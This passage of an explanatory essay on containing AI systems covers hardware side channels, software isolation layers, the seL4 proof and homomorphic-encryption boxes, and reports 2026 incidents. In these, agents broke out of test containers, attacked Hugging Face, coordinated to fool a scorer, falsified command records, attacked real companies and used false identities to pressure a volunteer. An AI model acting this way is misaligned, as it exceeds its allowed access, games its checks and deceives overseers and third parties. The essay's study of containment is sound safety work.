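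The numbers a processor works on can also affect how much power it uses. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) had graphics processors multiply tables of the same size with different contents in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. The contents alone changed the power use by almost 40%. So a fixed sequence of operations does not produce a fixed power trace, and a daemon that could influence the numbers could in principle send a signal through the power supply.

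A daemon would have much less freedom than the researchers, who chose their numbers to test the effect, for example by including many zeros. Its numbers would also have to produce the network's normal answers, or its activity might show up in the output. Other work on the same chip would add noise, and someone would have to be measuring the power. The 40% figure shows that the physical effect is large, but it doesn't measure how much information a trained network could send through it.

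Another obstacle is that the daemon may not know enough about the hardware. A network could learn general facts about processors from its training data, but operators can run copies of the same weights on thousands of machines, and the cells vulnerable to Rowhammer differ from one memory module to another. Thompson's circuit performed less well when moved to another part of the same chip. An attack that depended on such details would probably fail on most machines unless the daemon could adapt it.

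Adapting requires feedback, and a network normally gets no information about how long a pass took or whether a bit changed in memory. Ordinary training doesn't provide this feedback either, because gradient descent calculates its adjustments from the mathematical description of the network, which leaves out heat and radio waves. Thompson's search, by contrast, scored the chip's actual behaviour. Training could still favour a physical effect if the score depended on one, for instance by rewarding a system for writing fast programs. Without feedback of this kind, an attack through the hardware from a single pass seems very unlikely. This judgement is based on what such an attack would need, since none of these experiments tested a daemon.

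An agent that writes and runs code is in a much better position. It can choose a program's instructions, look up the processor's model and measure how long the program takes, so it could have all three things a daemon needs. The program that Kim and colleagues used to cause memory errors needed no special privileges. The agent would still need considerable skill, as well as permission to run code that gives it enough control over memory.

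Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a case from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. According to one of its researchers, the system found where the evaluator stored the correct answer in memory and changed that answer to make the task easier. This was a software exploit and did not involve a hardware fault. An agent looking for a way around a restriction would probably try such software routes first, because they need much less knowledge of the physical machine.

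One defence is to run the code the agent submits on a second computer, separate from the one that holds the AI. A memory fault on the second computer could not then damage the AI's own program. Under the definitions used here, the second computer is part of the world, so harming it through submitted code is a Cartesian attack. A guarantee about outputs would have to cover what that code might do there, including causing hardware faults. The two computers also need a connection to exchange code and results, and a flaw in the software that handles it could let the code reach the AI.

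## Attacks that break through the software layers

An AI agent that runs code depends on several layers of software, each meant to confine whatever runs above it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke through some of these layers during a routine test, although nobody had asked them to.

### What each layer should guarantee

Suppose a model writes a command to run a short program. The inference program, which runs the neural network, turns the network's numerical output into text and passes the command on. The short program runs in a container, a restricted space with its own view of the computer's files and other programs. The container relies on the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which controls the memory and files each program can use.

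In a data centre, the operating system often runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. A virtual-machine manager divides the physical hardware among several virtual machines. Firmware, the software built into the hardware, starts the system up. Network rules control which other computers the machine can contact.

| Layer | What designers rely on it to do | What can follow if it fails |
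|---|---|---|
| Inference program | Turn the network's results into text or approved tool calls, and do nothing else | The system acts in ways its designers never counted as outputs |
| Container | Keep a program away from files and programs outside the container | The program reads or changes other programs' data |
| Kernel | Enforce permissions for memory, files and devices | The program reaches every container that shares the kernel |
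| Virtual-machine manager | Keep virtual machines apart from one another and from the hardware controls | The program reaches every virtual machine on the computer |
| Firmware | Start the computer with the intended software | Nobody can trust the checks that later software makes |
| Network rules | Allow connections only to approved destinations | The program exchanges data with outsiders |

A single failure can make the software model false. Suppose the agent's code runs on the same kernel as the inference program, and a flaw in the kernel lets that code write to the inference program's memory. The machine may then stop calculating the designers' function f, even if every other layer works. If the network rules fail instead, the machine may still calculate f, but data can leave by a route the designers didn't list as an output.

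Designers often stack layers so that an attack has to defeat several. If two layers fail independently, each in 1% of attempts, both fail in one attempt in 10,000. But if every layer lets programs use the same internal server, an attack may be able to bypass them all through a flaw in that server.

### Giving each program only what it needs

The principle of least privilege is that each program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that puts next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. This agent needs access to only one weather service and one file. An agent with general control of the user's computer could also read private documents or send emails.

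Pirch and colleagues argue that designers should treat the language model as an operating system treats a user, whose requests must all go through the kernel. In their comparison, the program that runs the agent acts as the kernel and decides which tool calls to carry out. Many agents also have written safety instructions, but these differ from permissions enforced by the program because only the model applies them, and text it reads later can override them.

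Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents that run on people's own computers. All four mixed trusted instructions with untrusted data in the text they gave the model. The agents also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code might also be able to get past the file checks. The researchers think that established operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

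Even when least privilege is perfectly enforced, the agent keeps the permissions it needs. The weather agent could still write a false forecast in the spreadsheet, which would be a Cartesian attack. Least privilege also depends on the kernel or other program that enforces it, and that program may have flaws.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known attempt to rule out such flaws is seL4, a microkernel, meaning that it contains only the few functions that need full control of the machine and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. seL4 enforces least privilege with capabilities, tokens that each identify one resource and what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for a file's memory cannot request access to that memory.

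In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code matches its specification. The specification describes what the kernel should do in response to every possible request. The theorem can be written as

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows,

which means that the code never does anything the specification forbids. This holds for any series of requests, including one that a daemon has chosen carefully, so nobody has to foresee the attack. It also rules out whole families of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

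The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. The work took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools that other projects could reuse. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for 30 million lines would take about 38,000 person-years, so this method suits small kernels.

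The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program directly. Other proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from changing or reading data without permission. But the proof about reading data does not cover timing, so two programs with no permission to communicate might still signal each other through a shared cache.

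The hardware assumption also excludes Rowhammer, because the proof assumes that a value in memory stays the same until an instruction or an approved device changes it. If a memory fault altered the record of a program's permissions, seL4's code would still work correctly, but it would enforce the altered permissions, which nobody had granted.

If p is again the probability of harm by routes other than the permitted outputs, then

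p ≤ p(kernel) + p(other software) + p(hardware).

A proof like seL4's can make the first term very small, but it doesn't change the other two. It also assumes people have set the permissions correctly. In the 2026 incidents, the weak points were mostly in other software and in how people had set up the tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a container with no direct internet access and got the software packages it needed from an internal server. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

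The agents broke this boundary. On 9 July, one of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet. The network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got around them by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

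*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

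Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the correct answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, whereas OpenAI's report describes a search for solutions to the tasks. The scorer OpenAI used did not read the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

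Agents had already left one another messages on the package server in May, and by the end of that month some had reached the internet through it. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server in this way, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

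OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. It stopped the tests, removed the package server from the research system and, on 25 July, stopped all use of the internal model. Its new design requires risky code to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network control. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It reached this conclusion in hindsight, when it already understood the attack. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

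### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network and was told that the test was a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left an internet connection open, and the models could use it without breaking through any barrier.

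In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

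The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on, reasoning in two that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded from mistaken evidence that it was still in a simulation. The unreleased model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond more appropriately, but three incidents with different tasks are very weak evidence of a trend.

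Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Four days later, it told the affected organisations it could reach. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training and changes to the company's security and organisation.

### Open internet access in a British government test

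The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In late July, it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says no agent tried to break out of this environment.

In 10 of the runs, however, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But most of the actions came from one long series by a single agent, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

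In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

AISI ended the runs within an hour of its first alert, which came from general security monitoring. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It is now adding one, tightening network controls, and checking that the task can be solved in the intended way. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Agents also went beyond the task in some runs where the instructions were adequate.

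### Were these attacks Cartesian or non-Cartesian?

Whether the three incidents are Cartesian depends on where the designers put the boundary. If the boundary is around the model, the commands the model sends are its outputs, and the container and package server are part of the world. All three incidents are then Cartesian, because any machine that calculated the same function would send the same commands. If the boundary is around the test environment, only what that environment allows out counts as an output, and the incidents fall into different categories.

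| Incident | Intended boundary | What happened to it | Kind, with the boundary around the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No direct internet access and no contact between agents | Agents broke it | Non-Cartesian |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | No internet access | A setup error left it open | Non-Cartesian |
| AISI, July | Isolation from AISI's systems, with internet access allowed | It held | Cartesian |

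The Anthropic case resembles the computer with an overlooked wireless card. The harm came through a route that the designers had not listed as an output, and nobody broke in or out. AISI had listed internet access as an output but misjudged what the agents would do with it.

Kosoy's definition refers to the model the designers assumed, which favours drawing the boundary around the environment. OpenAI says it meant to give each agent a usable computer and control the network separately, and Anthropic thought its tests were sealed. A designer who wanted a proof covering every command the AI could send would have to draw the boundary around the AI instead, and the proof would have to allow for unknown flaws in the package server.

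These incidents involved test environments, supporting servers and other organisations' computers, not a model rewriting the program that runs it. The closest case was a technique some ExploitGym agents developed to replace part of the system that carried out their commands. The record could then show one command when the machine had run another. Wijk and colleagues found successful uses of the technique in about 7% of the records they studied, all apparently small tests. Any safety check that relied on those records would have used false information.

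Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI had described its environment wrongly before anyone attacked it. The agents' first message board, in May, used a password that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. The agents were never isolated, because they could all write to the same server. That explains how they began to communicate, but not how they reached the internet in July. To do that, they had to get around a control that had just blocked them, which is strong evidence of a breach.

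In Anthropic's case, the false description explains more. The models were told to attack and that nothing outside was real, and they had an open connection. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it says the line is not perfectly sharp. The four Opus 4.7 runs are the hardest to explain this way, because the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

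### Was there a daemon?

Harmful behaviour alone does not show that a model has a goal its designers did not choose. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI says its agents acted to complete their assigned task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July attack, similarly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

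OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, and found examples in the models' training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs. Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged it too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

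Reward hacking does not rule out a daemon, because training can reward the wrong goal. The agent in the maze earned full reward for seeking red things as long as every door was red. Similarly, training may have produced a model that plans to satisfy the scorer by whatever means it can find. The agents' behaviour fits this reading quite well. They knew they could use only one specified flaw, worked for days on ways to fool the scorer, and tried to hide from it what they had done. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway.

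Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. But OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board. Some of the volunteers also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

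OpenAI later found that the instructions and software from its coding product could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. Because the behaviour depends so heavily on the setup, it looks more like a habit from training than a fixed aim, although an agent with a fixed aim might also behave differently where it expected to be caught. Testing the models on many unrelated tasks would help to distinguish these explanations. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

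Their evidence has other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say that any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long records. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

On this evidence, "daemon" fits the July agents only in the broad sense of a trained model that pursues the wrong goal, and even that is uncertain. The reports contain no evidence of a separate agent hidden inside a model's reasoning, the kind Kosoy's work mainly concerns. The case for a daemon is weakest in Anthropic's tests, where attacking was the assigned task. AISI's agents chose to deceive people without being told to, but AISI can't yet tell when they understood that those people were real.

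## Hiding the computation from itself with homomorphic encryption

A kernel proof, a faster memory refresh or a metal shield blocks attack routes that someone has already identified. To also block routes nobody has thought of, Kosoy's 2018 agenda proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. A daemon could still think, but its thoughts would exist on the machine only in encrypted form, so its decisions would have no detectable effect on the machine's physical behaviour. Kosoy wrote that this could in theory eliminate non-Cartesian daemons completely, though it would require far more computing power.

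### Christiano's cryptographic box

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He imagined researchers who have built a powerful AI, Hal, that may be dangerous. They want Hal to design a safe AI, and they have an automatic test that recognises one. They could refuse to read anything that fails the test, but Hal would still have to run on a computer that gives off heat and radiation. Christiano thought it was hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those, so he proposed the following procedure:

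1. The researchers encrypt Hal's program and all the information it needs, and a computer runs the program without decrypting it.
2. Hal produces a design for a new AI, also in encrypted form, and the researchers destroy Hal.
3. The computer applies the test to the encrypted design, and the researchers decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the design passed.
4. If it failed, they stop. If it passed, the computer runs the new AI under encryption, and the researchers decrypt only its output.

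Such encryption was very new when Christiano wrote this. Cryptographers had wanted it since the 1970s, but nobody knew whether it was possible until Craig Gentry constructed the first scheme in 2009. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry (2010) explains that someone without the key can carry out even a very complicated calculation on the data and return the result, still encrypted. He had cloud computing in mind, where customers want to keep their data secret from the company that processes it. Christiano's box instead uses the encryption to protect the outside world from the program.

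### Adding and multiplying hidden bits

A toy scheme shows how a computer can calculate on data it cannot read. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the key holder picks a small random number r and a larger random number q, and calculates

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, the key holder divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd or even:

m = (c mod p) mod 2.

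This works because dividing by p removes pq and leaves a remainder of m + 2r, which is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0.

Let p be 1001. With r = 3 and q = 5, the bit 1 becomes 5012. With r = 2 and q = 7, the bit 0 becomes 7011. Each bit has many encryptions. For example, 3005 also encrypts 0.

The computer has only the encrypted numbers, but it can add and multiply them. Adding or multiplying two of them does the same to their remainders, as long as the result stays below p. The sum of the remainders is odd if exactly one of the two bits is 1 (XOR), and the product is odd only if both bits are 1 (AND). Together with a constant 1, these two operations are enough to build any calculation on bits.

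| What the computer calculates | Remainder after division by 1001 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5012 | 7 | 1 |
| 7011 | 4 | 0 |
| 5012 + 7011 = 12,023 | 11 | 1 |
| 5012 × 7011 = 35,139,132 | 4 × 7 = 28 | 0 |
| 7011 × 5012 × 5012 | 4 × 7² = 196 | 0 |
| 7011 × 5012 × 5012 × 5012 | 4 × 7³ = 1372, which leaves 371 | 1 (wrong) |

The last row should give 0, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. But 1372 is larger than p, so dividing by 1001 leaves a remainder of 371, which is odd.

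The toy scheme is not secure. An attacker who guesses that the remainders in 5012 and 7011 are 7 and 4 can subtract them to get 5005 and 7007, whose largest common factor is 1001, the secret key. There are so few small remainders that the attacker could try them all. Practical schemes use much larger numbers and different mathematics, but they also hide each message behind a small random term.

### Noise and how to remove it

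Cryptographers call the small random term noise. It keeps the message secret, but it grows with every operation and eventually makes the answer wrong. A larger key allows more operations. To multiply 100 numbers that each have a remainder of 7, the toy scheme would need a key p larger than 7¹⁰⁰, which has 85 digits. Each encrypted bit would then take up more than 280 bits.

In Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, the computer refreshes a noisy number without learning what it contains. The key holder encrypts the digits of the secret key and gives the computer the encrypted digits. The computer then runs the decryption calculation on the noisy number, using the encrypted digits in place of the real ones. Because the key is encrypted, the calculation produces a new encryption of the bit m instead of m itself. The noise in this new encryption comes only from the refresh, no matter how many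 operations came before.

This works only if the scheme can tolerate the noise from its own decryption calculation and at least one further operation. The toy scheme with p = 1001 can't, because it fails after three multiplications and decryption needs many more.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Computing while blindfolded* (2023) compares an encrypted message to a locked box with built-in gloves that stiffen with use. Before the gloves seize up, a worker puts the box inside a second box that already contains the first box's key, then uses the second box's gloves to open the first. In tests of Gentry's original method, each such refresh took up to 30 minutes. Later versions are much faster, but refreshing still accounts for much of the computing time.

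Designers can avoid refreshing if they know in advance how many operations must run in sequence. A single pass through a neural network has a fixed number of layers, so they could choose a scheme with enough room for all of them. A long answer takes many passes, each depending on the words produced so far, so the scheme would need either much more room or regular refreshes.

### Why a daemon could not use the machine

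The security argument compares two programs. Let A be an AI that contains a daemon, and let B be a harmless program of the same length that gives the same outputs, perhaps by looking them up in a list. Let D be any test that someone without the key could run on the machine or its surroundings in a reasonable time.

1. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell an encryption of A from an encryption of B. This is what it means for the encryption to be secure.
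2. The computer carries out the same operations in the same order, at the same memory addresses, whichever program it has.
3. Suppose D gave noticeably different results for A and B. Someone could then take an unknown encrypted program, run it, apply D, and learn which program it was.
4. That would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, D gives nearly the same results for both.

If D is the question of whether the machine's physical effects have caused harm, then

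P(harm through the machine | A) ≤ P(harm through the machine | B) + ε,

where ε is the small advantage that the best practical attack on the encryption would have over guessing. If B has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, for example by overheating the machine, A's chance is at most one in a million plus ε. The unknown quantity p from the earlier 1% example, the probability of harm by a route other than the outputs, now has a limit that doesn't depend on the daemon's abilities. Nobody has to list the side channels.

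The second step rules out ordinary branching, in which a program tests a condition and then does one thing or another. The computer can't read the encrypted condition, b, so it must calculate both possible results, x and y, and combine them as bx + (1 − b)y. This equals x if b is 1 and y if b is 0. A loop must always run for its maximum number of steps. The running time and the pattern of memory accesses are therefore the same whatever the daemon does.

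The daemon could still choose whether a particular bit is 0 or 1. But in the toy scheme it wouldn't know p, q or r, so it couldn't tell whether the machine's memory held 7011, 3005 or some other encryption of 0. The machine's power use would still vary with the data, but the data would look random, so the daemon couldn't turn its choices into a recognisable signal.

Kosoy lists two main assumptions. The first is that the mathematical problem behind the encryption is hard, even for quantum computers. The second is that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the physical universe, as current physics suggests, or at least that a process in the box couldn't use any more powerful physics. The second assumption is needed because the test D could be any physical process around the machine, so the argument fails if physics allows calculations that would break the encryption.

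The first assumption is widely accepted but unproven. The security of current schemes depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, no known quantum algorithm does this efficiently. A comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, apparently by Christiano, calls security without any such assumption "wildly out of reach". Proving such security would be even harder than proving P ≠ NP, an unsolved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

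AI may also make these lattice problems easier to attack. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green says that AI is getting better at breaking codes just as the world is moving to new quantum-resistant methods. He thinks the timing is good unless AI solves all the problems behind these methods, because any that it fails to solve will deserve more confidence. If the lattice problems became easy to solve, an outsider who could pick up the machine's emissions might be able to read the daemon's messages in them.

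Encryption would also help with delegation. Kosoy's theorem assumes that an action has the same effect whether the agent or the adviser takes it. She suggested that this might be true if both were programs inside the encryption.

### Where the protection can fail

The security argument doesn't cover the computer that decrypts the answers, which holds the secret key and handles the AI's output as unencrypted data. If that output exploited a flaw in the decryption software, the daemon could take over the only machine that can read everything. That computer should therefore do as little as possible, and perhaps run a small verified kernel such as seL4.

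Even a perfect cipher doesn't protect the machine that applies it. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy used an encryption device called the 131-B2. Its method, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable if used correctly. A Bell Labs researcher noticed that the device caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and that these revealed the original message.

The decryption computer can also reveal the key through how it handles errors. A customer who receives a damaged result normally asks for it again. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes how a dishonest processing company can work out the key by sending back altered results and watching how the customer reacts. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind against every major scheme. The security argument covers an attacker who can see encrypted data, but not one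 who also learns which altered data decrypt properly.

A daemon inside the encryption would need help to do this, because it controls the hidden bits rather than the encrypted numbers. But an intruder on the main computer could alter the numbers directly. One remedy is for the main computer to prove that it performed the right operations. In cloud computing, such a proof may reveal details of a company's secret model to the company's customers. This matters less if the same people own the model and hold the key. Producing the proof also takes more computing power.

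Someone could also steal the key. With the key and access to the main computer, a thief could read or rewrite the AI. Kosoy suggested generating the key from quantum randomness and keeping it far from the AI's hardware, with only encrypted data passing between them. Christiano worried that any calculation with the key might leak it through radiation. He thought it might be possible to do those calculations on a quantum computer without a leak, or even to destroy the key and use a new cryptographic method to reveal the final message. Researchers later extracted keys from carefully written software on Apple's processors, so his concern was reasonable.

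Several people could also each hold part of the key, so that decryption would require a minimum number of them to cooperate. This would protect against a single thief and against an owner who wanted sole control of a powerful AI.

With bootstrapping, the main computer always has an encrypted copy of the secret key. Cryptographers haven't found a way to exploit this, but they also haven't proved that it is safe using only the usual assumptions, so they assume that it is, which they call "circular security". Designers could avoid this assumption with a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but they would need a new key for every refresh.

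Encryption makes hardware faults less useful to a daemon, though they can still spoil the answer. If a memory error changed the last binary digit of 7011, the number would become 7010 and decrypt to 1 instead of 0, so the AI would no longer calculate the designers' function. But the daemon couldn't aim the error. A pattern of memory accesses that caused faults would also cause them with the harmless program B, so designers could look for such faults before running the AI.

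That reassurance depends on where the pattern came from. The argument compares two encrypted programs with the same unencrypted structure, such as the number of layers in a network and the order of operations. It doesn't show that the structure itself is safe. If designers searched over possible structures and scored each one by its speed on real hardware, the search could settle on a pattern that depended on an unknown physical effect, as Thompson's search did when it designed circuits on a real chip. If an earlier AI wrote the code, it could have built in a harmful pattern on purpose. In either case, encrypting the weights afterwards would leave the pattern in place, and B would be just as dangerous as A.

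Designers can avoid this by fixing the structure before training begins. They could write a simple interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and give it the whole AI as encrypted data. Everything that training had influenced would then be encrypted. Encryption doesn't normally hide the length of a message, so they would also have to pad every program to the same length. An interpreter adds work to an already slow calculation.

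### The answer still has to come out

Decryption restores the AI's answer exactly, so a manipulative letter is just as persuasive as it would have been without encryption. In the formula above, A and B give the same outputs, so comparing them cannot reveal any harm those outputs cause. Encryption therefore does nothing against Cartesian attacks, which need separate limits on outputs.

Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), compares the remaining problem to dealing with a hostile genie in a bottle. The genie is far more intelligent than all human scientists together, but its owner can filter its messages in any way before reading them. Encryption confines the AI, as the bottle does the genie, but the owner still has to design the filter.

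The safest questions have a single answer that a computer can check. If researchers ask for the prime factors of a large number and discard anything incorrect, the AI's only choice is whether to answer. If they ask for a delivery route below a certain length and 1,024 routes qualify, the AI can send a 10-bit message by choosing among them. If they ask for an essay, the AI has almost unlimited choice.

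Christiano's original plan needed a much harder filter, one that could recognise a safe AI. One commenter objected that the proof methods Christiano had in mind were meant to help well-meaning programmers preserve good intentions while building an AI, and wouldn't work on a finished AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI could find the proof. But he accepted that defining safety formally might be just as difficult. When another commenter argued that an AI would find some weakness in the box, Christiano answered that the weak point was the safety test rather than the quarantine.

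Encryption helps least when an agent acts through tools. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026 by sending commands to other software. If OpenAI had encrypted only the model, the computer running it would have had to decrypt every command before the other software could run it, and the same attack would have worked. To confine the agents, OpenAI would also have had to encrypt the rest of the test environment, including the virtual machines and the package server.

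Encryption also hides the AI from its operators. OpenAI now relies partly on monitoring its models' written reasoning, which nobody could read if the models ran under encryption. Decrypting the reasoning for a human monitor would give a daemon another output it could use to persuade someone. A second program could check the reasoning under encryption and reveal only one bit, alarm or no alarm, but encryption would slow that program too, and it might miss things a person would notice.

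### How much slower an encrypted AI would be

In 2023, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada quoted a Google product manager who said that the company's encrypted applications typically ran 1,000 times slower than ordinary ones. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 forum post, puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would then take from almost three hours to about 116 days.

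These are general estimates, not measurements of a particular language model on particular hardware, and they predate the models and chips of 2025 and 2026. The post's supporting example also seems inconsistent with its range. In that example, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally, which would be a several-billion-fold slowdown. Part of the difference may be that many schemes pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted message and process them together, so the time for one multiplication is a poor guide to the time for a large batch.

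The post's formula also overestimates the computation needed. With bootstrapping, refreshing an encrypted number takes the same amount of computation however many steps came before, so the total grows with the number of operations performed. The post's formula instead includes a factor of 2ᴸ, where L is the number of operations that must run one after another. Each extra step would therefore double the computation, and at 100 steps the factor would be about 10³⁰.

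Most of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition, which homomorphic encryption supports directly. Between layers, however, a network may have to replace every negative number with zero. This requires comparing each number with zero, which takes many encrypted operations.

Networks that normally save computation by using only some of their weights for each word would lose that saving. If a network chose one of eight parts to run, the computer would have to run all eight to hide the choice. Leaving the choice visible would take less computation, but a daemon could then use it to send up to three bits with each choice.

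Dedicated chips could reduce the slowdown. The forum post suggests that several breakthroughs in algorithms and manufacturing might bring it down to between 10 and 100 times. It argues that a chip can't eliminate the slowdown, because encryption increases the amount of data and the number of operations by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The lower estimate of 10 doesn't quite fit that argument, and would require better algorithms as well as better chips.

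Commercial practice suggests that the amount of computation homomorphic encryption requires is still a serious obstacle. *Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026) reports that companies running AI models in the cloud mainly protect private data with trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. These have known side-channel weaknesses and require customers to trust the chip's manufacturer. They would also be a poor substitute for encryption against a daemon, because they protect a program from outsiders and the daemon is already inside it.

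Kosoy thought the slowdown might make a safe AI uncompetitive, but she described two situations in which its developers could tolerate the slowdown. By the time someone discovers the right algorithms, computers might already be far more powerful than those algorithms need. Or a national or international project might have orders of magnitude more computing power than its rivals. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, the project would need 1,000 times its rivals' computing power just to keep up.

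Christiano, who apparently wrote the comment, is more sceptical. He thinks even a tenfold slowdown would probably be too much, and that ordinary protection against side channels would be much less burdensome. He also doubts that such attacks will be an important part of the problem, because he expects companies to give AI systems wide powers long before a tightly confined AI could change the world. The case of the agents that reached Hugging Face through software fits that expectation better than it fits the idea of an attack using radio signals.

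### Encrypting the training

If designers encrypt only the finished AI, a daemon that arises during training can act before the encryption starts. *FHE Can't Save Us* therefore considers encrypting training, safety work and evaluation together, and decrypting the model only if it passes. The post concludes from the general slowdown figures that this is infeasible, but it reports no encrypted training run.

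A 1,000-fold slowdown would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to roughly $100 billion, and a 90-day run on the same hardware would take almost 250 years. Even a tenfold slowdown would raise the cost to $1 billion, which the post argues no company under competitive pressure would pay.

There is less reason to encrypt training for a network that only predicts text than for an agent that runs code, because the text predictor gets almost no feedback from the physical machine. But an agent's commands must be decrypted before outside software can run them, so agents, which are the most likely to attack the machine during training, are also the hardest to keep fully encrypted.

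### Splitting the calculation between machines

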